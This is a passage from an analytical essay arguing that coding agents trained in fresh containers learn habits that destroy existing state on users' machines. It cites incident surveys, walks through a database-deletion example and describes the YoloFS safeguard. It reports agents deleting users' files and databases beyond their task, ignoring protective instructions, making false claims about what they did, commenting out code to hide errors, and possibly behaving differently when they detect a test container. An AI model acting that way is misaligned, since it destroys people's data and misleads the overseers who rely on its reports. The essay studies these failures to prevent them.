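where k and p set the curvature. Each further unit of effort costs (1 + kx)<sup>−p</sup>, which falls as the attempt gets longer. With k = 1 and p = 0.5, for instance, a unit costs 1 at the start and 0.1 after 99 units. Cursor wants quick answers to easy requests and more thought on hard ones, which is what most users want too. But "delete the old logs" is an easy request, and one where a check matters a great deal. The curve makes the check most expensive there.

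Other reward terms can accidentally have similar effects. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) describes a coding agent that loses reward for certain command errors. A common way to check whether `settings.json` exists is to run `ls settings.json`, which returns an error if it doesn't. In a clean container the file usually doesn't exist, so the agent could lose reward for checking, depending on which errors the developer counts. The same system has a separate penalty for attempts in which a command is rejected, so developers can evidently build some caution into the reward.

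A tight time limit works like a penalty on extra checks. Yuan and colleagues stopped their agents after 300 seconds, and the average attempt took between 228 and 277 seconds, depending on the model and the type of sandbox. If running out of time means failing, a check that raises the chance of it by two percentage points lowers the expected reward by 0.02. Sun and colleagues' 90-minute limit is much less likely to have this effect.

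Agents can also learn to skip work even when the reward doesn't penalize length. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, an inaccurate grading model often passed wrong fixes. After about 20 training steps, the attempts became drastically shorter because the agent had learned that short, invalid solutions could pass. With a better grader, the number of turns fell only gently while the reward rose.

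### Caution learned from text

Before reinforcement learning begins, a model has already learned habits from pretraining text, which includes a lot of advice about backing up files, listing a folder before deleting it and trying a command in preview mode first. This is the best objection to the idea that training in fresh containers makes agents careless, since an agent that is already cautious doesn't need to learn caution from reward.

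If the objection is right, an agent will keep checking after training in which checks don't lower its reward, and the habit will weaken only where they do. A developer could test this by putting a model on the same cluttered machine before and after reinforcement learning and counting how often each version checks before it deletes. If the two versions checked equally often, training on clean machines would not have weakened the habit.

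Whether a model keeps its old habits depends partly on whether reinforcement learning penalizes it for drifting away from an earlier version. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the drift. Cursor uses one, but many developers have removed it. *SWE-Master* drops it, *Beyond the Verdict* sets its weight to zero, and Kim and colleagues train without it. Those three systems therefore have no such penalty to help preserve habits that don't affect the reward.

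Kim and colleagues observed one habit fading in this way. In the second of five training rounds, the agent fairly often issued several tool calls at once. By the end it did so only 1.71% of the time, although no term in the reward penalized it. They could bring the habit back by training on earlier attempts that showed it. Caution with files might fade in the same way, but nobody would notice in a container that holds no files anyone needs.

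### Checks that help to pass the tests

Reinforcement learning can make an agent more thorough rather than hastier, as it did in a run by Du and colleagues. The share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. Before its first edit, it opened an average of 3.5 different files at the start of training and 6.9 at the end. The number of turns per attempt rose from 46.6 to 83.1.

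In the model's terms, these checks increased the expected reward on net. An agent that rereads its edit catches mistakes that would have failed the tests, and no length penalty offset the gain.

This supports another objection, that agents do face the consequences of their actions within an episode. If so, we can expect agents to be careful with anything the tests depend on, including a user's source code. But we have no reason to expect care with a folder of notes that no test opens, and the checks that Du and colleagues counted are mostly of the project's own files.

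Experience within an episode may encourage agents to mistake a user's files for their own. Every file in a training container came from the image or from the agent. If the agent finds a folder called `output_old` that the task doesn't mention, the folder is likely to be its own earlier work, and deleting it is reasonable cleanup. On a laptop, the same reasoning leads the agent to delete the user's results. If this happens, agents should make the mistake most often late in long sessions, when they have created many files and no longer have a full record of them.

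### Whether habits carry over to other machines

Recent evidence indicates that habits from training carry over to other environments, though unevenly, so they matter to users. Kim and colleagues trained their agent in a harness with five tools and then tested it in an unfamiliar one that offered only a command line. Its success rate there was 56.4%, compared with 43.8% for the original model. Its habit of using fewer turns carried over too. It averaged 87.1 turns, compared with 100.5 for the original, and reached the turn limit in 9.8% of attempts instead of 31.6%.

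Du and colleagues found a less consistent pattern in a model from another developer, KwaiKAT. It scored 3.4 points higher than the model it was built from in Claude Code, the harness KwaiKAT uses for its reported results, but 0.4 points lower in another harness, OpenHands. Du and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause. Both studies changed the harness and ran standard coding tasks, so they provide little evidence of how far a habit carries over from a clean container to a used laptop, which is a bigger change than a new harness.

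Cursor designs its training to avoid a mismatch with real use. The agent trains with the same tools as in the product, connected to a copy of the product's servers, on virtual machines that can run a browser and a desktop. During training, the team noticed that the model had started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the terminal. The team adds rewards to discourage such habits. This works for habits that are visible during training, but the team couldn't see that an agent would delete a user's photographs if the training machine had none.

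A model may, though, be able to tell a container from a real machine and act differently on each. Containers have many clues: the agent is often the administrator, the home directory is almost empty, the project may be in a folder called `/testbed`, and Docker usually leaves a file called `.dockerenv` at the top of the filesystem. If an agent is reckless in containers but more careful on somebody's laptop, its recklessness in containers would be harmless, and experiments there would exaggerate the danger.

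This is possible, but the agent would have to learn to be careful on laptops from something other than these rewards, since no episode took place on a laptop. The clues are also unreliable. Cursor runs its training machines on the same platform as its cloud agents, which do real work for customers, so an agent that was less careful whenever it recognized that kind of machine would be less careful with customers' work too. A researcher could test the objection by putting identical clutter in an obvious container and on a machine made to look like a laptop. If the objection is right, the agent should make fewer unchecked deletions on the laptop-like machine, whereas an agent with one fixed habit would behave the same on both.

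### What existing files show about their owner

A used computer also contains information about how to treat it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues pointed out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot gets there. If someone has been walking around a room for a while and a vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been avoiding it. The robot can infer that it shouldn't break the vase without being told.

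Their method considers many possible sets of preferences and asks how likely a person with each of them would have been to leave the room in its present state. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(preferences given the state) ∝ P(state given the preferences) × P(preferences)

Suppose a folder of notes has been on a laptop for three years, and that an owner who valued the notes would still have them with probability 0.9, while an owner who didn't would still have them with probability 0.3. Finding the folder then triples the odds that the owner values the notes. Finding temporary files is weaker evidence, because people leave them in place whether or not they want them.

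In a container that nobody has used, the calculation gives no information about what users want. A build script put every file there and would have done so whatever any user wanted. The state is therefore equally probable under every set of preferences, and the calculation leaves their relative odds unchanged. Shah and colleagues included a similar case, in which a vase stood in a distant corner where the person had no reason to go. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from finding it intact.

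A fresh home directory holds no evidence of anyone's wishes, and an agent that reasoned perfectly would conclude this. Training there therefore can't reward the agent for inferring what people want. The repository is an exception, because people wrote it over several years and their comments, tests and file layout show what they wanted to keep. An agent can learn from this to respect existing code, and training rewards it for doing so through the tests that must still pass.

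Old files added to a task image would need the same kind of history to be useful. A real user's home directory, copied with permission, would contain drafts kept next to final versions, backups in odd places and folders that had been kept through several cleanups. A hundred files of random text from a script would make the container look untidy without changing the odds.

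## What a task image holds and what a working computer holds

Several collections of task images are public, along with the files that build them, so anyone can see what an agent finds when an episode begins. Nobody publishes the contents of developers' laptops in the same way, and information about them is less complete.

### Three public task images

Epoch AI picked the Django task described earlier at random from SWE-bench and published the task's build files. The build starts from Ubuntu 22.04 and installs Miniconda, which manages Python versions. It creates an ordinary user called `nonroot`, but commands still run as `root` by default, and the home directory is `/root`. One script then sets up Python 3.6. Another downloads Django's repository, gives every user permission to change anything in it, resets it to one commit with `git reset --hard` and removes the link to GitHub. The scripts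 add no passwords or keys.

One of the build commands would do damage on a developer's laptop. It uses `>` to write a line to `.bashrc`, the file of commands that the shell runs when it starts. This replaces the whole file, whereas `>>` would add the line to the end. The replacement is harmless in the image because the file contains only Ubuntu's defaults and some lines from an earlier build step, but a developer's `.bashrc` may contain years of shortcuts and settings.

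*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) built more than 8,100 tasks from old commits in Python projects. To get an old version running, its scripts try combinations of Python and library versions until one works. The agent gets a shell, a file editor and a search tool, but no internet access. The original fix for each task changes at most 100 lines outside the tests and deletes at most one function or similar piece of code. An agent in these containers has little reason to delete anything except files it made itself.

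Jain and colleagues trained by imitation, but others use such images for reinforcement learning. *SWE Task Setup*, a documentation page for the agent-training framework AgentFly, assigns the R2E-Gym images to training and the SWE-bench images to evaluation. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on a coding model, lists 9,873 container environments from three public collections. The model's developers had to build the containers for one of these collections themselves, and they chose the Python version by the year of the commit.

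Images for terminal tasks can be even barer. According to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, a task author who uses a custom base image adds a program that keeps a terminal session open and another that records it, and sets the working folder to `/app`. The image must be Debian or Ubuntu. The harness copies in the tests only after the agent has finished. A task can also have several networked containers, so some agents find a running database or web server, but only where the task's author put one there. Terminal-Bench was designed on the assumption that agents, being unreliable, would work in sandboxes.

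### Credentials on developers' machines

Some of the best figures on developers' machines come from Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through software packages, collected passwords and access keys from infected machines, and uploaded them to GitHub, where researchers could count them. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 44% of the compromised machines held more than 10 of these secrets and 5% held more than 100. The company's chart covers about 6,900 machines.

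The figures are only a rough guide to laptops, because GitGuardian classified 59% of the machines as servers that automatically build and test software. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, which used a different method, put only 23% of the infections on developers' own machines. A laptop could hold more or fewer secrets than a build server. Of the 33,185 different secrets GitGuardian found, only 3,760 still worked when it checked. Some owners had probably canceled theirs after the attack.

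Each working credential was also stored in about eight places on average. A later program from a related family searches 469 locations, by GitGuardian's count. An agent can therefore come across a password while looking for something else, and the password may open a system the user never mentioned.

### Nine kinds of existing state

The table compares a typical task image with a typical working computer. Each command listed is common and works well in the image. An asterisk marks a row whose description of working computers is based on general knowledge, not measurement.

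| Kind of state | In a task image | On a working computer | Command | Result on the working computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory and `HOME` variable* | `HOME` is `/root`, which holds a few setup files | `HOME` leads to documents, settings and keys | `echo "…" > ~/.bashrc` | Replaces the owner's shell settings with one line |
| Uncommitted and untracked work* | None, as the repository is at one commit | Half-finished edits, notes, results | `git reset --hard` | Discards uncommitted edits to tracked files |
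| Databases and occupied ports* | None, unless the task needs them | Databases with real data; servers for other projects | `fuser -k 8000/tcp` | Stops whatever is using port 8000, perhaps another project's server |
| Several versions of one tool* | The right version is already selected | Several projects may share one installation | `pip install -U numpy` | Upgrades NumPy for every project that shares it, and may break some |
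| Links that lead out of a folder* | Rare, and the target is disposable | A `data` folder that is really a link to another disk | `rm -rf data/*` | Deletes the files on the other disk |
| Cloud-synchronized folders* | None | Desktop or Documents, copied to other devices | `rm -rf old_exports` | Removes the copies on other devices too |
| Stored credentials | None | Often more than ten | `env` | Prints any passwords kept in environment variables into the session |
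| Remote infrastructure* | No link to a shared repository; often no internet | Shared repositories, live websites, cloud servers | `git push --force` | Can remove colleagues' commits from the shared branch |
| Other people or agents at work* | None | An open editor, a colleague, a second agent | `git switch main` | Changes the files under a second agent in the same folder |

The Django image resembles a laptop in having several installations of Python: one from Ubuntu, one from Miniconda and one for the project. The image's start-up file selects the project's installation, so a plain `pip install` puts packages there. On a laptop, the same command puts them in whichever installation the owner used last, or in a shared one.

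The container has no link to a shared repository (the row on remote infrastructure), so `git push --force` fails with an error and does no harm. The agent can learn from this that the command is useless in the container, but not that it would be dangerous on a machine with such a link.

Developers also use Macs and Windows computers, while these images all run Linux. Linux treats `README.md` and `readme.md` as two files, but a Mac with the usual settings treats them as one, so an agent that creates `readme.md` there overwrites the project's existing `README.md`.

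### A database named "app"

Suppose a developer has written a small web shop and asks an agent to get the tests running. The shop keeps its data in PostgreSQL, a database server, and the settings file gives the database's name as `app`.

In a task image with PostgreSQL installed, the tests fail because there is no database called `app`. On the developer's laptop they fail for another reason: the code expects a column called `discount`, which the existing database lacks because nobody has updated it. The same three commands fix both problems:

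```
dropdb --if-exists app
createdb app
./create_tables.sh
```

The first command deletes the database if there is one, the second creates an empty one, and the third runs the project's script for adding the tables. Deleting first is a sensible habit in a container because it clears away anything left over from the agent's earlier attempts. The `--if-exists` flag prevents an error when there is no database to delete.

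In the container, `dropdb` prints a notice that the database does not exist and skips the deletion. The other two commands run, the tests pass and the reward is 1.

On the laptop, `dropdb` deletes eight months of orders, product descriptions and customer notes that the developer had entered or imported. It prints nothing, since PostgreSQL prints a notice only when there was nothing to delete. The tests pass here too, and the agent truthfully reports that they are running.

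PostgreSQL stores its data outside the project folder, so `git status` looks the same before and after the deletion. The copies that Claude Code saves before editing files don't include the database. PostgreSQL can't undo the deletion, so the developer needs a backup.

PostgreSQL refuses to delete a database while another program is connected to it. If the shop is open in the developer's browser, the first command may fail with a message that other users are accessing `app`. A careful agent would stop there. In a container, though, the "other user" is nearly always a test process that the agent left running, and `dropdb --force` solves the problem by disconnecting it. An agent that learned this fix in training may also use it on the laptop.

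The agent could have checked quickly by running `psql -l` to list the databases on the server and one more command to list the tables in `app`. Better still, it could have created a second database called `app_test` and pointed the tests at it, which works on both machines without destroying anything.

Of the two claims about training, the case supports the default-assumption claim if the agent deleted `app` without first listing the databases, and the side-effect claim if it listed them, saw `app` and deleted it anyway.

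### How often agents look first

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, measured something close to this. They turned questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help, into tasks in Docker containers, and collected about 8,100 successful attempts from each of four models. They then calculated

targeted observation ratio = actions preceded by a look at the relevant path / all actions

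Reading a file before editing it counts as a look, and so does listing a folder before creating a file in it. Looking at an unrelated folder doesn't count.

| Model | Actions preceded by a relevant look | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 39.3% |

The strongest model looked least before acting and still solved the tasks, which fits the idea that looking first is seldom necessary in a fresh container. The ratio does not measure careless deletion, because it includes every action, and many are harmless, such as creating a new file in an empty folder. Yang and colleagues also did not test the same models on cluttered machines, where the models might have looked more often.

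More looking also seems to help with the task itself, at least for a weaker model, which gives developers a reason besides safety to want it. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate the recorded attempts. The larger one scored 14.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts with more relevant looks, and 11.8% after training on its attempts at the same tasks with fewer.

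### Machines that look lived in

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in the company's cybersecurity tests. In one of them, the cyber range, a model tries to carry out an attack across an imitation computer network. According to the card, these networks have less "noise" than real ones, meaning "details and distractors from having been lived-in". This makes the best line of attack easier to find, so the test may overstate what the model could do on a real network.

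OpenAI made this remark about how hard its tests are, so it is weak evidence about the machines on which OpenAI trains coding agents. But it does show that a leading developer can build an elaborate imitation network and still leave out the mess that people make by using one. That mess makes an attacker's work harder, and a coding agent told to free up disk space might delete it.

OpenAI has also deliberately varied the state of training containers. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), an early version of its coding agent often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. OpenAI trained it in containers where important files were missing or the repository was the wrong one, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. On artificial test cases, the share of correct admissions rose from 15% to 85%. Training on unexpected states can therefore change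 an agent's behavior considerably. However, these containers left things out, while the trouble with a laptop is usually that it holds more than the agent expects.

Other researchers are adding existing state, mainly for computer-use agents, which operate websites and ordinary programs as well as files. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a method in which language models invent a person and plan that person's activities day by day. A program then updates the databases and files to match, so the machine on day 30 contains the results of the previous 29 days. The program always gives the same result, so every attempt can still start from the same state. The machines have about 50 local files on average, far fewer than a real laptop. The verifier checks whether the agent completed its task.

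*MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents rather than training them, provides a computer set up for a character called Michael Scott, with a browser profile, personal files and accounts on 17 imitation websites. The websites' databases hold about 42,000 rows of his emails, orders, bank transactions and other records.

Even machines like these are tidier than real ones. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) lists temporary downloads, duplicate drafts, abandoned files and screenshots among the things its artificial computers should have more of. An agent asked to tidy up a user's computer would pick out roughly the same files. Checking matters most for these files, because one of the duplicate drafts may be the version the owner wanted to keep.

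### Agents that work in the cloud

Some users run agents on machines that aren't full of old files. When OpenAI introduced the cloud version of Codex in 2025, each agent worked in its own container, which held the user's code and the software the user had specified. The container's internet access ended before the agent took over. OpenAI said this arrangement prevented an agent from destroying data in a remote database, which it might do with internet access, and from destroying data or spoiling settings on the user's own computer, which it could do if it ran there. Codex can also run on users' own computers, by default within a sandbox.

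Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* says that the cloud machine running the agent normally copies the project from GitHub, not the user's disk, so users have to upload their latest commits first. The agent can't see untracked notes or uncommitted edits, which stay on the laptop. For developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform, *Cloud environment setup* says that every session gets a fresh Linux container.

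If the owner of the web shop had used one of these services, the `app` database would not have existed unless a setup script had created it. The agent could have run the same three commands without losing anything. The state gap therefore depends on the product as well as the model, and it can be close to zero for a cloud agent.

Users can widen the gap again through a container's settings. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes settings for internet access and for environment variables, which many programs use to find servers and passwords. PostgreSQL's tools, for example, read the server's address from a variable called `PGHOST`. If a developer sets it to the address of a database server that the whole company shares, supplies the password and allows the connection, running `dropdb --if-exists app` in a new container deletes the company's `app` database.

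Anthropic recommends running Claude Code locally for work that needs the user's own settings, tools or environment, so the jobs that stay on laptops tend to be those that depend on existing state. This makes it hard to learn much by comparing data losses in the cloud with those on laptops. A model that never checks before deleting would still destroy very little in the cloud, because most of what it could destroy is stored elsewhere.

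## A survey of 290 public reports of agents misusing files

Most of what outsiders know about agents damaging files on users' own machines comes from posts by the people it happened to. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, sorted them by harm and cause, and built a filesystem intended to prevent such losses. ("YOLO", for "you only live once", is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking for approval.)

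The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, the public threads where users report bugs to developers. The rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The 290 reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code has the most, with 97, followed by Codex with 61. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

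The survey classes only 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, meaning that harm was confirmed. Another 49 are exploits, or demonstrated attacks, and 83 are weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated impact. Some of the weaknesses are complaints about too much protection, such as a harness that keeps asking for permission after the user has chosen "don't ask again".

The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to work out their definitions. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers refined the definitions as they reviewed its output. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched their own, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

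### What happened to the files

The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that don't give the answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project in 42%: system files 15%, the user's files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologized 21%, made false claims 11% |
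| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully or not at all 40% |

Clean training machines are most plausible as an explanation for harm outside the project, where a task image contains very little and verifiers seldom check. If we leave out secrets, where the usual harm is a leak, such harm makes up 29% of the reports.

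More than half of the harm stayed inside the project. Some of it was damage that training does penalize, such as replacing source code with placeholder text or cutting a file to zero bytes. An agent that does this in a container usually fails the tests, so a missing penalty doesn't explain this damage well. In several reports, the cause was a faulty editing tool in the harness, which emptied or deleted a file during an ordinary edit.

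The 68% fits either claim about training. A successful deletion usually prints nothing, so the agent may not have known that anything was wrong. Alternatively, it may have known what it had deleted and treated the loss as unimportant.

The 83% is probably too high for losses in general, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. Someone whose agent deleted an old folder of notes in March may not look for it until September, and may not suspect the agent by then.

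### The causes and the two claims about training

Zhong and colleagues trace each report to the model, the harness, the user or some combination of these. The model is a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105.

The harness often counts as a cause because its protections failed to stop the agent. In 77 reports, for example, rules for the built-in tools didn't apply to the shell, so an agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could print it with `cat`. In most of the reports where the user counts as a cause, 80 in all, the user had let actions go through without approval.

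A guardrail's failure to stop a deletion doesn't explain why the agent attempted it, so the higher count for harnesses doesn't make training less important. But the researchers found no fault in the model in 122 of the 290 reports, so training on clean machines is not a plausible cause of those.

Zhong and colleagues did not classify the reports by how developers had trained the models, so the last column of this table is an interpretation, not a finding of the survey. A report can fall into several categories.

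| Fault in the model | Reports | Possible connection with clean training machines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal, such as deleting files the user wanted to archive | 76 | Missing care in some cases, a misread request in others |
| Wrong scope, such as deleting the whole project when asked to delete only the agent's own files | 50 | A default assumption if the agent didn't look first, missing care if it did |
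| Incorrect tool use, such as bad quoting around a path | 27 | No false belief about the machine, but missing care if a second look would have caught the slip |
| Ignoring an instruction | 38 | Missing care, if the instruction protected files |
| Losing an instruction when the harness shortened a long session | 28 | None |
| Prompt injection (following instructions that an attacker hid in a file or web page) | 21 | None |

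The two claims differ over what the agent knew, but these categories describe only what it did. The paper's list of sources describes each report in one line, which sometimes helps show what the agent knew. At least a dozen describe an agent discarding a user's uncommitted work with a Git command such as `git reset --hard` or `git restore`. In a task image, these commands can discard only the agent's own changes.

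Other reports match other differences between task images and working computers. One agent followed links out of the folder it was deleting and erased the user's Windows profile folders. Another mistook empty iCloud placeholders for the documents, copied them, and then deleted the originals. On Windows, an agent used `/dev/null`, the Linux way to throw away unwanted output, and created files called `nul` that users couldn't delete. This also reflects a default assumption that the machine runs Linux, as all the public task images do.

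Some of the reports fit the side-effect claim better. One agent discarded the user's unrelated edits to make a "clean" pull request, so it had presumably seen them. Another deleted a backup of the Git history while tidying up.

Most of the reports don't show whether the agent failed to check the files or misjudged what it saw. In one, a user asked an agent to remove a folder only if it was empty, and the agent removed it with files inside. It may have skipped the check, or it may have seen the files and mistaken them for duplicates. We would need the record of its commands to know which.

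### A filesystem that shows what each command changed

The researchers say the misuse happens because agents and users have too little information about what commands do to files, and too little control over it. Their remedy is YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary disk.

YoloFS holds back every change until the user accepts it. Like a container's writable layer, it keeps edits and deletions apart from the original files, and the agent's later commands run as if the originals had changed. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself.

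YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and a journal keeps the abandoned changes in case abandoning them was a mistake. An agent can't unread a password, so YoloFS can also pause a command that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user about that file.

YoloFS covers only what the agent's own commands do to files. In the web-shop example, `dropdb` would still delete the orders, because it passes the request to a PostgreSQL server that was already running outside YoloFS.

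To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects, each with an ordinary command that also does hidden damage. In one project, the linter, which should only check code for mistakes, deletes source files. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and never told the agent to watch for damage.

| How the project hides the damage | Tasks | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with YoloFS |
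|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | Damage in all 3 | Agent undid 2 |
| In a script that another file calls | 3 | Damage in all 3 | Agent undid 2 |
| Behind three or more steps | 2 | Damage in both | Agent undid both |
| In a compiled program without source code | 3 | Damage in 2, asked the user in 1 | Agent undid 2 |

Other agents did little better without YoloFS. Copilot also let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini did so in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its question didn't mention the hidden effect.

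With YoloFS, Claude Code corrected itself in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them as part of the job, though the user could still have rejected them.

### Missing information and missing care

The readable scripts are the most informative case, because the agent could have foreseen the damage by reading a project of at most 26 lines. Claude Code on its own still caused the damage in all three tasks. When it was given a list of changed files without having to ask, it undid the damage in two of the three.

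In the earlier model of when a check is worthwhile, YoloFS reduces c, the effort of checking, almost to zero. An agent that had learned to skip checks because they weren't worthwhile would behave much as Claude Code did here. But an agent trained on cluttered machines might behave the same way, and the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

The eight corrections are evidence against a strong version of the side-effect claim, because an agent wholly indifferent to files outside its task would have left the files deleted. But the corrections may not have come from concern for the owner. After the linter deleted two files, Claude said that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", which is a judgment about what linters do.

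In the other three tasks, the damage looked normal for the command. A deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder. An installer replaced the project's settings with standard ones, including the `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords. A repair tool rewrote two settings files. Claude saw all of these changes and considered them expected.

In these cases the agent had complete information about the files but didn't know whether anyone needed the old versions. On a laptop, the old `.env` may be the only copy of somebody's passwords. The agent can't learn this from a list of changed files, so it would have to ask the owner or be more reluctant to overwrite files.

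The experiment has some limits as a test of how careful agents are. YoloFS gives the agent both a list of changes and an easy way to undo them, and no run provided one without the other. The paper reports only one result for each task and harness. The damage came from a script someone else wrote, whereas in many of the reported losses the agent chose the destructive command itself. An agent may be more willing to undo a script's unexpected behavior than its own decision.

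The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying, deleting or searching for a file. Some of the paths led outside the project or through a link. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded in 99% of the tasks and interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Fewer interruptions matter because users who tire of answering requests tend to turn them off. The test program approved the requests automatically, so the results don't show how carefully users would review them.

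### A second collection of failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started from a larger pool of 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 failures. The annotators agreed almost perfectly on two validation samples. Agents destroyed data or code without authorization in 134 of the failures. Only breaking an explicit instruction was more common, with 221 failures.

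The factors that Al Hasan and Biswas assign to each failure match the two claims more closely than Zhong and colleagues' categories do. In 136 failures, the agent acted on a false belief about the system, the code or its own plan. In 141, it treated something critical, such as a file of passwords, like any other file. The false beliefs resemble default assumptions, and the mishandled files resemble missing care. Because the two counts are nearly equal, this collection gives no reason to prefer one claim to the other.

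However, the match is loose. One agent proposed deleting working code because it relied on project notes that were eight days old. It held a false belief that it hadn't checked, but the belief had nothing to do with the machine being new.

The labels also depend partly on what agents wrote about themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 failures to "reward exploitation", such as hiding an error instead of fixing it. In their example, the agent wrote, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code". Such an admission is weak evidence that training caused the behavior.

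Destructive operations were most common in bug fixing (77) and in setup and configuration (65). The setup count may be high because used computers have a lot of existing state that agents seldom encounter in training, but it may also be high because users often ask agents to do setup. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that they can't estimate the risk of any type of task.

In a sample of 15 failures, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the harness, the software around it, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more fault with harnesses. The choice of material can explain much of this difference. Al Hasan and Biswas excluded six systems whose issue pages were mostly about tool and usage problems, while Zhong and colleagues kept many complaints about permission prompts. The two collections also aren't fully independent, since both draw on the public issues for Claude Code and may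 include some of the same incidents.

### The missing denominator

Neither collection can tell us how often agents destroy files, because nobody has counted the sessions in which they didn't. An estimate would need two more numbers:

rate of harm = harmful sessions in the survey / (all sessions × share of harmful sessions that reach the survey)

The 158 incidents are equally compatible with very different rates of harm, as two sets of invented figures show. If users ran 10 million sessions and one harmful session in a hundred reached the survey, agents did harm in about one session in 630. If users ran a billion sessions and one harmful session in ten reached the survey, the rate was about one in 630,000.

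For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is safer. Claude Code may have had more users, or users more inclined to report problems on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues also don't compare rates between models, although their reports span two years in which developers replaced the models several times. Al Hasan and Biswas, however, give monthly counts for one fault, forgetting earlier context, which fell from 22 cases in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that newer models' longer memory may explain the drop, but too few reports include the model version to check this.

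*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a collection's percentages depend on its sources. Of its 487 records of agent-related events, 336 involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 24% of those involve real harm. Without the ten websites that supplied the most records, the figure rises to 40%. Of the registry's 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 did real harm. People seldom report harmless mistakes, so this doesn't mean that agents' mistakes are nearly always harmful.

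Session logs could supply a denominator. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains more than 28 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, including calls from sessions that failed. A researcher could count the deletions and check how often the agent looked at the files before deleting them. But these agents work in GitHub's cloud, so the count would measure their behavior there, not the losses on users' laptops. *SWE-chat* (2026) has logs from hundreds of real users of eight coding agents and may be more useful for studying those losses.

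*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions. Agents themselves corrected about a fifth of their operating errors, such as wrong paths or malformed commands. The study attributes these corrections to the shell or tool, which often exposes such errors at once. If a wrong path doesn't exist, the agent gets an error message, but if it leads to somebody's folder, a deletion succeeds without warning.

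Artificial tests also have a known number of tasks, so a rate can be calculated. *SNARE* (2026) tested 20 combinations of agent and model on harmless requests, and the agent took unauthorized actions in 19.51% of the tasks. The scenarios were designed to provoke this behavior, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but the test can't show by how much.

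## Cases in which agents overwrote or deleted existing data

Individual cases can't establish how often agents cause harm, but some are detailed enough to show what an agent did before it deleted anything. The cases here date from July 2025 to September 2026. Several are each based on a single user's post and are identified as such.

For each case, it helps to ask whether the same commands would have been harmless in a fresh container and what kind of error the agent made. The agent may have held a false belief about existing state, as the default-assumption claim predicts, or been careless with a deletion, as the side-effect claim predicts. It may instead have disregarded an instruction, which an agent could do whatever machines it had trained on.

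Some of these agents apologized when the user asked what had happened, and the press quoted the apologies at length. The classifications below are based on what the agents did, or on what they wrote before doing it, not on the apologies.

### Variables that pointed to the home directory

In the week of 14 July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, began reporting that it had deleted their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three of these reports, each made by the user affected. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, said he lost nearly every file on his Mac after giving Sol a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said he lost a production database, the live database behind a working product. Joey Kudish said Sol deleted files it should have left alone.

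OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports", and on 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, posted an explanation that Willison (2026) reprints. In the most common pattern, the model tried to set `HOME`, the variable programs use to find the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

Changing `HOME` for a while is a normal precaution. Many programs save settings in the home directory, and a temporary one keeps them from touching the user's own. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't include the commands, but these three, invented for illustration, would cause the loss:

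```
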